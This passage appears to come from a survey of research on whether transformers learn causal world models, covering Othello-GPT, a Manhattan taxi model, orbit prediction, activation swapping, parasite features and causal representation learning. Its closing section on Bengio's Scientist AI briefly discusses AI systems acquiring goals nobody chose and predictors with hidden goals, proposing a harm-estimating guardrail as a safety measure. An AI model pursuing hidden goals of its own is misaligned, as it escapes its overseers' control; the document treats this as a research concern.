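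This theory counts predictions as decisions, so it could apply to a language model that answers questions about described interventions. If the model answered well across a wide range of interventions, including unfamiliar combinations, it would have an approximate causal model of the domain they cover, however entangled its features looked. Accuracy on ordinary text or a handful of unusual cases would not meet the theory's conditions. A model that failed across such a range of interventions would lack an accurate causal model, even if researchers could interpret every neuron.

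## Transformers trained on small known worlds

Researchers need to know the right answers to test whether a model answers correctly under many interventions, but nobody has a full description of the world behind ordinary text. They therefore train transformers on sequences from small worlds whose states and rules they know completely, such as a board game or a street map. They can then compare the model's behaviour with the rules and train probes to read the true state from its activations. They can also edit the activations and check whether the predictions change as they would if the state had changed.

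The best-known early example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and others presented in 2023. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. The model was trained only on lists of moves, but its top prediction was nearly always a legal move. Probes could recover the contents of each square from the model's activations, and when the researchers edited the activations to change what a square contained, the predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the changed board. Neel Nanda and others later found that linear probes worked much better when the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. The network's variable combined a disc's colour with whose turn it was, which is a mild case of mixed factors.

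The most thoroughly studied case is a transformer trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. Two research groups examined the same trained model and reached nearly opposite conclusions about its map of the city. They disagree mainly about superposition and the interference it causes.

### Learning Manhattan from directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned taxi rides into lists of directions. Each list gives an origin and a destination, then moves such as "N" or "SW", and ends with a token for arrival. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers generated three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the length of each street, and random walks. They trained separate transformers from scratch on each kind to predict the next token.

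All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, as were 96 to 99% of their complete rides between new pairs of places. A linear probe correctly identified the taxi's current intersection in 91 to 99% of cases.

However, legal next moves are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

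They therefore devised stricter tests. One, called "compression", checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The true map scores 1 on this test, the random-walk model scored 0.50, and the other two models scored 0.10 or less. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's rides, adding a false street only when real ones could not explain a ride. This map had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they drew a second map from true rides with errors added at the same rate as the model's. It was much closer to the real map, so the model's mistakes were not just random slips in copying directions.

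The researchers also tested detours by replacing some of the models' turns with other legal ones chosen at random. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-path model's share of valid rides from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid rides with half its turns replaced, and 74% with three quarters replaced. These detours are interventions in the strict sense, since the model no longer determines the replaced turns. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map.

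### What the activations contain

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. To find a direction for each intersection, they averaged the residual stream over many visits to that intersection and subtracted the overall average. They could then identify the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current stream. At layer 18, this gave the correct intersection on at least 90% of new visits for 99.6% of the intersections.

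The researchers tested whether the model uses these directions by "teleporting" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, and its destination is one move north of X and one move east of another intersection, T. At layer 11, the researchers subtracted the direction for X from the stream and added the direction for T. If the model uses the represented position, its next move should change from north to east. In a sample of 200 such scenes, the model made the correct move for T 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections, and never without an edit. Across all scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test.

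The activations also contain information about where streets lead. During ordinary rides, linear probes predicted which intersection the taxi would reach by each legal move, including moves it did not make. At intersections left out of their training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time. The model therefore represents the effects of actions as well as the current position, which a world model in the fuller sense requires.

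Beckmann and colleagues found that the model represents the direction to the destination separately from its map, in a circular representation they call a goal compass. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of the longest rides that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. The model's legal moves and its ability to head toward the destination thus depend on different parts of its activations, and an edit can disable one while leaving the other mostly intact.

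The positions are in superposition. The researchers found directions for 4,516 intersections, more than the stream's 1,600 dimensions, and 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variance among those directions. The average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48°.

The directions for two intersections overlap by 0.073 on average, compared with 0.020 for random directions in the same space, so the width of the stream does not force them to be this crowded. The stream also has to hold other information, but some of the crowding seems to reflect how training arranged the intersections. Intersections with the same set of legal moves have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91% of the directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's.

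### How a faithful map produces illegal turns

If the map is this good, the illegal turns need another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues trace them to the way the model locates the taxi on its map. After subtracting the average, one can write the stream as

v = s·u_T + r

where u_T is the unit direction of the true intersection, s is the strength of the position signal, and r is everything else. A wrong intersection whose direction has overlap c with u_T gets a score of c·s + r·u_wrong. It beats the true one when

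r·u_wrong > (1 − c)·s

For example, if the signal is 500 and the overlap is 0.65, noise has to contribute more than 175 to put the wrong intersection ahead. If the signal drops to 250, about 88 is enough. When the wrong intersection is ahead, the model favors moves that are legal there, and one of these may be illegal where the taxi really is.

The signal weakens in situations that were rare in training. Half of the training rides began within nine moves of the destination, but in the rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map, the median distance was 32 moves. The model also reproduces the wandering in its training data, so on a long ride it may have made 60 moves and still be 20 or more from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the harder test, and they account for 57% of the rides in which the model left the map. To confirm the mechanism,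 Beckmann and colleagues took states in which the position was correctly represented, weakened the signal and added noise, and the model then produced illegal moves.

Grouping intersections by their legal moves limits the damage from confusing them. When c is high, a little noise can make the model confuse two intersections, but such pairs are also the most likely to share legal moves. When the model recovers from a slip, the wrong intersection typically has an overlap of 0.65 with the true one and allows all the same moves. The model determines its position partly from its record of recent positions, so it can correct itself on a later move. When a slip ends in an illegal move, the overlap is typically 0.38 and the two intersections share only a third of their legal moves.

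Interference between similar directions does not explain every failure. About a quarter of the illegal moves followed a slip to an intersection whose direction overlapped with that of the true one. In another quarter, the true intersection still had the highest score, but other active intersections promoted an illegal move. In 29%, the signal was so weak that the leading wrong intersection had almost no overlap with the true one. Beckmann and colleagues do not count these as superposition errors. Another 16% occurred when the model was close to ending the ride early.

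The researchers then strengthened the signal by adding the true intersection's vector at layer 11 after every move. This raised the share of rides with no illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. On rides with detours, where the researchers forced the least likely legal turn three quarters of the time, it raised the share that reached the destination from 63.1% to 71.9%. The intervention requires knowing the taxi's true position, so it helps explain the failure more than it fixes it. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so a weak position signal at that layer cannot be the only problem.

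The low compression scores have a similar explanation. In all 146 sampled pairs of routes, the model represented the same, correct intersection after both routes, yet 94 pairs failed the test. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and only moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The test therefore mostly measures how hard the rest of the ride is, and a low score does not show that the model confuses the two routes.

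Vafa and colleagues were right that the model is unreliable, but wrong to infer that it had no faithful map. The model sometimes uses its accurate map incorrectly, which is still a problem for anyone who wants correct answers about detours. This is easier to fix than a missing map, because the parts that need repair exist and respond to edits. None of these experiments changed the street network itself. Closing a street would change the rules of the world, so it would be a harder test of a causal model.

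### Training data and objectives

The same methods give very different results for models trained on other routes. Beckmann and colleagues compared several of these models, including two from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). The first two models below have the same architecture, and the last two share a narrower one.

| Training | Width | Intersections decodable | Next intersection read correctly | Angle to nearest neighbour | Rides with no illegal move | Detour rides that succeed |
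|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy shortest paths | 1,600 | 17.1% | 12.2% | 38.0° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 1,600 | 99.6% | 89.2% | 48.1° | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks | 384 | 99.7% | 81.9% | 47.1° | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, next-latent | 384 | 99.9% | 94.8% | 42.2° | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The amount of training does not explain the difference between the first two rows, since the model trained on noisy shortest paths processed about 8.4 billion tokens and the random-walk model only 4.7 billion. The random walks did contain more distinct data, because the other model went through a smaller collection five times. The figure of 17.1% overstates the contrast because it counts only intersections that the simple average identifies at least 90% of the time. The linear probe of Vafa and colleagues read the position correctly in 92% of the noisy-shortest-path model's states. That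 model has information about position, but not as a fixed direction that works in every context. Editing its states with the average directions moved the taxi successfully in only 31.5% of scenes, compared with over 80% for the random-walk models.

Random walks probably help because they include many different turns at the same intersection. On a shortest path, the position and destination largely determine the turn, so the data contain little information about where other turns would lead. Random walks meet the condition, from the theory of controlled systems, that actions must vary even when the state is the same. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello models. A model trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly regardless of the detours they forced, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

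Teoh and colleagues changed the training objective instead of the data. Ordinary next-token training gives a transformer no reason to summarise the past in one vector, because attention can look up earlier tokens whenever they are needed. In next-latent prediction, a small additional network g has to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current vector and the next token:

h(t+1) ≈ g(h(t), x(t+1))

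Training adds the error of this prediction to the usual next-token loss. The additional network is not needed afterwards.

If h(t) gives the correct probabilities for the next token, and g correctly predicts h(t+1) from h(t) and that token, then h(t) is provably a belief state, meaning that it contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. This is because repeating the two predictions gives the probabilities of every possible future, so h(t) must already contain all the relevant information. But a belief state can still mix its variables, because any invertible recoding of it is also a belief state.

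In their own tests on Manhattan, next-latent prediction raised the share of rides that were valid despite random detours from 85% to 95%, and the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. The effective number of dimensions in the final-layer vectors fell from 160 to 53. However, most of these gains may come from predicting further ahead. A model trained to predict several future tokens also reached 95% with detours and had an effective dimension count of 58, though its compression score did not improve.

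The gains on ordinary text were small. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters, and average accuracy on standard benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, while next-token prediction got slightly worse. A street map has a compact state that is easy to define, but the equivalent for a collection of web pages is less clear.

In Manhattan, data coverage seems to matter more than superposition. The model trained with next-latent prediction represents intersections with directions that are closer together than those in the other narrow model, yet a wrong intersection is the most active one in only 0.24% of its steps, compared with 0.56% for the other. The wide random-walk model has the most dimensions but also the highest error rate, at 1.52% of steps. The narrow models trained for six times as long, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width, but it shows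 that closely packed directions can support reliable navigation.

The two explanations are connected because poor coverage determines where the position signal is weak, and interference then affects which mistakes follow. The data also shape the representation. Early in training, a narrow random-walk model grouped intersections without reliably distinguishing them, and further training separated them. After 3,000 of 300,000 training steps, it represented the exact set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of the intersections were reliably decodable.

 

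### Orbits without forces

A model trained on data with good coverage can predict accurately without learning the right variables. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in those positions. The researchers then asked whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

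The researchers reasoned that a transformer that had learned Newton's laws should need only a little more training to predict forces. They gave the transformer the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then described its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Searches on five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same method recovered the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

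Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on separate rules of thumb for different parts of the data, which would resemble a fractured representation. But their test measures what the model learns from further training, and the taxi model shows that inferring a network's contents from its failures is risky.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the network in *From Kepler to Newton* and found that the orbit model had never formed a good map of space. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token with a random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were initially unrelated. After training, the best linear readout explained only 86% of the variance in the coordinates, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. In a simpler test with one coordinate, using fewer bins helped a great deal, while widening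 the vectors beyond about eight numbers brought little improvement, so lack of width was not the cause.

Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on plain numerical coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, probes could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because together they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

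The models with the longer history made better predictions, so choosing a model by its accuracy would favour the ellipse. But if an intervention such as a collision changed the planet's speed, an ellipse fitted to its old positions would be wrong, while the force at its current position would still be right. Liu and colleagues did not run this experiment. They also probed the activations without editing them, so they have shown that the force can be read from the activations but not that the model uses it. Their results still make superposition an unlikely explanation for the original failure, because the encoding of the inputs and the length of the history mattered much more.

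### What carries over to language models

Language models are rarely trained on a world as thoroughly as the taxi model was trained on Manhattan. More often, a prompt describes a new situation and the model has to work with it immediately. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied this with small grids. They assigned an unrelated word to each cell and gave the models a random walk over the grid as a list of words. In open models from Google's Gemma 3 family and in OLMo 2, the vectors for these words gradually shifted until those for neighbouring cells were close together.

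The models then had to apply a rule, such as "move two cells down", which they could infer from a few examples. On a four-by-four grid, the open models were right only about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The models also struggled to continue the walk when it appeared in the user's message and they had to answer a few tokens later, but they continued it reliably when it was part of their own unfinished response. They represented the grid equally well in both cases.

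Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert, meaning it is present but plays no causal role in the task. This problem differs from all four kinds of entanglement. The grid is orderly and a probe would find it, but later computations do not use it.

Models that reason at length before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini 2.5 answered almost perfectly when the coordinates were in the prompt. These models date from 2025, and the results may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

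Other concepts inside language models are widely available for use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a set of them, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses the J-lens, which links directions in the residual stream to words the model may produce later. The J-lens gives one direction per token in the vocabulary, which is more than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Only a few are strongly active at a time. The J-space is the set of vectors that can be built from a small number of these directions, typically up to 25.

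The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, but it has a large influence on what the model can report. In one experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. When the researchers replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby. They repeated this with other categories, splitting each concept's full vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the part outside, even though the outside part contained about 93% of the vector's variance.

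These edits work because they account for the overlap. The method solves jointly for how much of each direction the vector contains, swaps the two amounts and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Researchers can therefore change one concept into another even when the directions overlap, at least when they know the relevant directions.

The J-space also contains the intermediate results of some calculations. The researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, and the J-lens showed "nine" at one depth and "seven" deeper in the network. Many parts of the network can read from and write to this space. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

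This falls well short of a causal world model. The J-lens finds concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the position of a block or the layout of a street may not correspond to one. Replacing one word with another also doesn't test whether the model represents how a change in one variable affects the others. The J-space does offer a plausible account of why some representations can be reused and others cannot. In another experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. It supplied one without "adjective" appearing in the J-lens, but the word did appear when the model was asked which part of speech came next. The same information can guide a prediction without being available for other purposes. The inert grids may be an example of this. Researchers could test that by checking whether a word's position on the grid ever enters the J-space, and whether putting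 it there lets the model apply the rule.

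## Attempts to build causal models on learned representations

The researchers who moved the taxi around Manhattan knew the street map and could check every edit against it. Anyone who wants a causal model of a less familiar world must first decide where its variables should be. Some researchers look for variables that a language model already uses. Others leave a trained network unchanged and learn a map from its activations to the variables, or train a separate causal model that the language model can query. One can also write the variables in ordinary words. Entanglement causes a different problem in each case, and it is often not the main problem.

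### Swapping activations between inputs

Causal abstraction treats a neural network and a simple algorithm as two causal models and compares how they respond to interventions. In one common test, a network receives four items and must answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. For A, A, B, C the answer is no, because only the left pair matches. One possible algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, stores the result, and compares it with the result for the right pair. If the network works this way, a researcher can take the stored result from another input, such as D, E, F, F, and put it into the run on A, A, B, C. The network should then answer yes, because it would treat neither pair as matching.

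This test requires knowing where the network stores the result. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the location. The method rotates the activations from both inputs, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. The usual score is the share of swaps for which they match.

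A rotation can undo some kinds of mixing. Suppose a network stores the positions of a red block, r, and a blue block, b, as r + b and r − b. The first input has r = 1 and b = 2, and the second has r = 4 and b = 7. Replacing the first input's r + b with the second's puts the blocks at 5 and 6, which matches neither input. After a 45° rotation, one coordinate depends only on r and the other only on b. Replacing the first coordinate now gives r = 4 and b = 2, so only the red block has moved. Mixed factors are therefore no obstacle here if a rotation can separate them and the researcher knows the correct result of each replacement.

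Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments for simple equality and for lexical entailment, the relation in which "dog" implies "animal". But the representation of entailment consisted of representations of the individual words, while the representation of equality did not break down this way. A perfect alignment therefore does not show that the variable is a basic unit of the network's computation. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions. This version also learns how many coordinates to swap, which researchers previously had to find by trial and error.

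### Maps that are too flexible

Rotations cannot isolate a variable that a network encodes along a curve. Doing so requires a more flexible map, but allowing any invertible map makes the test meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that every network that solves a task would then match every algorithm that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. These are mainly that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some activations produce each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then work like a look-up table. It identifies the two inputs from the swapped vector and replaces that vector with one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

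They demonstrated the problem with sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, swaps gave the algorithm's answer 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, the flexible map matched nearly perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps matched nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model.

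The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names it had not seen in training. Testing on new inputs is therefore one defence, and allowing only linear maps is another. In support of the linear restriction, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This may partly be because researchers mostly look for linear ones.

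Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that no later layer uses. The neuron's value is −1 when a sentence is about a man and 1 when it is about a woman. A negative value along a perpendicular direction makes the model write a singular verb, and a positive value makes it write a plural one. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both need "is", so suppose the value along this second direction is −0.5 for both.

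Suppose a researcher swaps the part of the activations that lies along the diagonal between the two directions. Putting the woman's value into the man's sentence adds 1 to both readings. The gender neuron moves to 0, which affects nothing, but the verb reading rises to 0.5 and the model writes "are". The swap makes the model appear to use gender to choose between singular and plural, which it never does. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a false variable a parasite feature, and they produced this one in a real model with a billion parameters.

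They also found a parasite feature where researchers had expected a real variable. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and an existing benchmark includes the hypothesis that models store whether the last digits add up to ten or more, in which case a 1 must be carried. If so, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They could not find this variable using rotations alone, but with a slightly more flexible linear map they found two dimensions in which such swaps worked well.

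But the model barely needed those dimensions. Removing them lowered its accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing two random dimensions. The map had combined two perpendicular directions, one that distinguished sums with a carry from those without and one that raised or lowered the answer by ten. The researchers caution that other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

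The two directions are perpendicular, so this failure could occur even in a representation with none of the four kinds of entanglement. A convincing alignment has to pass further tests, such as whether removing the supposed variable makes the model perform worse. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the researchers found that the same direction distinguishes the inputs and controls the output.

### Adding a map to a frozen network

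Researchers can also add variables to a trained network instead of searching for an algorithm it already uses. Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, tried this with a diffusion model, which generates images or video by gradually removing noise. They trained the model on videos of simulated physical systems, froze it, and ran it in reverse to turn each video frame into a vector. They then trained a small map from these vectors to a few coordinates, using extra information such as time or the commands sent to a robot. The map learned to place frames from similar contexts close together and frames from different contexts far apart. Finally, they estimated which variables at one moment influence which variables at the next.

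In a simulation of falling bodies, the two best versions of the map recovered every causal link correctly in all five training runs. The coordinates together explained more than 99% of the variance in the true state, but the average correlation between a single coordinate and its best-matching variable was only about 0.70. An even mixture of two independent variables would score 0.71, so the coordinates may well still have been mixed, although stretching each variable nonlinearly would also lower the score.

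The perfect causal graph is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers used the known states to align the coordinates before looking for causal links and told every method how many causes each variable has. Nobody would have either piece of information for a new system. An older method, iVAE, did nearly as well on the falling bodies and slightly better on a robotics task. The experiment does show that a network trained only to generate video can keep almost all the information about the physical state, even if it is mixed together, and that a small added map can extract it.

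Sandilya and colleagues also tested interventions on a simulated two-legged robot. From the same starting state, they compared a command to walk backwards with a command to stand still, and predicted the difference in speed over the next second. The predictions had the right sign and trend but were too small. Predictions for sideways movement were closer to the simulator's results. The commands were within the range of the training data, and they set the robot's inputs, not its hidden state. The test therefore resembles choosing among familiar actions more than predicting the effect of a new kind of intervention.

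### The same approach on language models

Few researchers seem to have tried this on the activations of language models, and the published attempts are small. The closest is by Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*. They assume that the activations at token t are a linear mixture of concepts z(t), which follow

z(t) = B₁z(t−1) + B₂z(t−2) + … + M·z(t) + noise

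The matrices B describe how concepts at earlier tokens influence those at the current token, and M describes how concepts at the same token influence each other. Training reconstructs the activations from the concepts while keeping the noise small and most entries of B and M at zero. The noise must not be Gaussian, because Gaussian noise can look the same after rotation, which would make the right axes impossible to identify.

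The method is practical because everything in it is linear. Song and colleagues report that it handled 1,024 dimensions on artificial data and recovered the true variables with a correlation of about 0.9, while one earlier method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions and another failed above 16. They also applied it to Pythia-160m, a language model with 160 million parameters. In legal texts, they found that a concept for "appeals" influences a later one for "affirmed", as when a higher court upholds a decision. To measure how clearly a link stands out, they divided its strength by the standard deviation of all the links. The strongest legal link scored 19.95, compared with 0.54 for a simple regression on features from a sparse autoencoder.

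This link may reflect legal writing more than how courts work. "Affirmed" tends to follow "appeals" in these documents, and the researchers did not test whether suppressing the earlier concept removes the later one. The proof also does not cover superposition, because it assumes a model has no more concepts than dimensions, here 768. The examples come from a version with 3,072 concepts, so the theory does not guarantee that the concepts in them are the true ones.

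*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) learns a causal graph over sparse features in GPT-2 Medium and uses it to choose which features to intervene on. On the paper's measure of downstream effect, these interventions scored 5.65, compared with 2.48 for features ranked without a graph and 1.03 for features chosen at random. This shows that the graph helps to find influential features. But a large effect may still differ from the one the graph predicts, and a causal model has to predict effects correctly.

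*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) reports an even smaller case study. It treats a story's background, condition and ending as three hidden variables and tries to recover them, and the links between them, from a language model's representations. The new method recovered the links more accurately than a rival method, but the paper calls for broader evaluation before recommending it. Recovering three known parts of a short story is also much simpler than modelling a world with thousands of unlabelled variables.

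### A separate causal model

A language model can plan using a separate causal model, so it does not have to contain the causal variables itself. In *Language Agents Meet Causality* (2024), John Gkountouras and others trained a causal model on observations of an environment and linked its variables to text descriptions. The language model could then describe an action, and the causal model would predict the result for the language model to use in planning. This worked better than planning with a language model alone, especially for longer plans. The two models exchange only text, so entanglement inside the language model has little effect on the simulation.

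The causal model still has the difficult task of finding variables in raw observations. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni et al., 2026) lists the conditions that theory has usually required to separate every variable when observations depend on them in complicated ways. Someone must know how many variables there are and intervene on each one alone, cutting it off from its usual causes, in two sufficiently different ways. Video of a real robot rarely meets these conditions, since one motor command may move several joints.

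They therefore aim to recover groups of variables instead. Suppose every available intervention changes both the shoulder angle and the elbow angle of a robot, in varying proportions. The method could separate these two angles from everything else in the video, such as the lighting, but not necessarily from each other. It needs at least as many different interventions as there are variables in the group, and the group must include all the direct causes of its members. In the earlier tap example, a group that contains the flow must also contain the position of the tap.

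Such a group may be enough for a planner that only chooses among familiar movements, but it can't show what happens if the elbow moves while the shoulder stays still. Mixed factors therefore remain a problem for this approach, though they result from a lack of separate interventions, not from the language model's width or training.

### Writing the links in words

Some environments come with named variables. An online shop may have separate systems for orders, payments, stock and shipping, and a language model agent can operate each one through a software interface. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* describes FedCausalCompose, a framework for learning how such systems affect one another. It records what happens in the other systems when the agent acts in one, checks which effects recur, and combines the confirmed links into a graph. Acting on the systems matters because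 their existing records may show that payment comes before shipping but not whether payment authorises shipping.

Under the paper's assumptions, finding the links does not take many trials. If there are 14 links and each has a 48% chance of showing up in any one round of interventions, 12 rounds are enough to detect them all with at least 95% probability. If the chance is only 13.5%, it takes 42 rounds. Missing a link can be a serious problem because mistakes accumulate. With a 6% chance of error at each step, a chain of nine steps goes wrong about 43% of the time.

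In the experiments, the language model received the links as a list in its prompt. In APIBank, a test in which agents use software tools, the agent succeeded in 7 of 194 attempts (3.61%) with only records of past events, 9 of 194 (4.64%) with links the method had discovered, and 11 of 194 (5.67%) with the true links. The improvement is consistent, but with so few successes it could easily be due to chance.

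Adding the links made the agent do worse in conversations with retail customers, but a short instruction to stay focused on the customer's main goal reversed this. In ALFWorld, where agents carry out household tasks described in text, the researchers varied the share of correct links from none to all. Success rates were 30, 45, 20, 35 and 40%, with no clear trend. They conclude that agents often ignore a plain list of links, and that tools help because each one already specifies what has to happen first.

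These variables are named and fully separate, yet the agent often failed to use them. Lepori and colleagues found something similar inside language models, which could represent a grid but not apply a rule to it. Separating the variables does not help if nothing connects them to the decision. The evidence is thin, however, because the researchers ran most of the tests only once, and they defined the systems and supplied the true links themselves.

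### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who hoped in 2012 that deep networks would disentangle the factors behind their data, now wants to separate agency from predictive power. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argues that an AI needs both the ability and the intention to do serious harm. He expects abilities to keep growing, so he concentrates on intentions. Current systems can acquire goals that nobody chose, from reinforcement learning or from imitating people. He asks whether an AI could understand the world without goals of its own. He takes physical laws as his model and says of them, "They don't care about you, they don't care about me."

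He calls the proposed system Scientist AI, and he founded a nonprofit organisation, LawZero, to build it. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given some context and its training data. The statements serve as the variables, including hidden ones such as causes and motives. Because the statements get their meaning from ordinary language, the system could in principle answer questions about things nobody has directly observed.

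Training on ordinary text would teach the system what people say, which is often false. Bengio therefore wants to rewrite the data so that every statement is true. A proven theorem can appear as a fact, but a post saying that a bridge is closed becomes "someone wrote that the bridge is closed". The system then has to explain why someone wrote it. Perhaps the bridge is closed, or the writer wants less traffic on that road. Users could later ask whether the bridge is closed, instead of what a person would say about it.

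Safety researchers call the broader problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, rather than what a human would say, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Bengio does not claim to solve it, since his system might answer "unknown" when it knows the truth. But he argues that its confident answers would be reliable given enough data and computing power. The system could then act as a guardrail for an AI agent that nobody fully trusts. It would estimate the probability of harm before the agent acts, and allow the action only if it was confident that this probability was below a limit set by people.

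The predictions must be causal because the guardrail has to predict an action's effects, even when that action rarely occurs in the data. The records in the umbrella example fit both causal directions equally well. A system with only those records should keep both explanations and give the city official a 55% chance of a wet street, halfway between 30% and 79%. That estimate would still be wrong, but the system would at least register its uncertainty and could signal a need for caution.

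Bengio also argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals by accident. He compares this to winning a game of Go with random moves, which has a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance if one move in 100 is good and the game takes 100 moves. Predictors that skilfully steer the world towards a goal should be similarly rare among all possible predictors. But rarity alone proves little, because training that rewards winning can find Go programs that win, however rare they are. The argument therefore depends more on his other conditions, which are that the system must not interact with the world during training and that training must not reward it for influencing events in ways that make its predictions come true.

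Writing the variables in words does not remove the problem of identifying them. When asked what might prove hardest, Bengio said the meaning of a hidden variable could drift from the words that describe it. He has arguments that this should not happen, but he cannot rule it out and suggests testing for it. If it did happen, the system could confidently answer a different question from the one people thought they had asked.

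### What each approach needs

| Where the variables are | What people have to supply | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| In the language model's activations | A candidate algorithm and the right answer after each swap | Language models, including one with 8 billion parameters |
| In a map added to a frozen network | Time, context or control signals, and known states to check the result | Simulated physics and robots, and small language models |
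| In a separate causal model | Observations under many different interventions | Simulated environments |
| In named links between software systems | Separate systems and trials of their actions | Small tests with language-model agents |
| In statements that may be true or false | Training data that separates facts from claims | Bengio's talk reports no experiments |

Learning a rotation or a small map takes little compute compared with training a language model. Getting the knowledge needed to test it is usually harder. To judge a swap, a researcher needs to know what the right answer would be, which is easy for addition but hard for an economy or a patient. A separate causal model replaces some of that knowledge with interventions, but many of those are expensive or unethical outside a simulation. Scientist AI would probably require the most resources, because Bengio wants to rewrite the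 kind of data that developers now use for frontier models and then train a new system on it.

The approaches also cover different parts of a causal world model. Kori and Russo list four parts: inferring variables from observations, predicting how actions change them, turning the result back into observations, and judging whether the outcome is good. Swapping activations shows at most how a network uses a variable for one task. Sandilya and colleagues infer variables and predict how they change, while the diffusion model can turn its own vectors back into video. FedCausalCompose starts with named systems and learns only how they affect one another.

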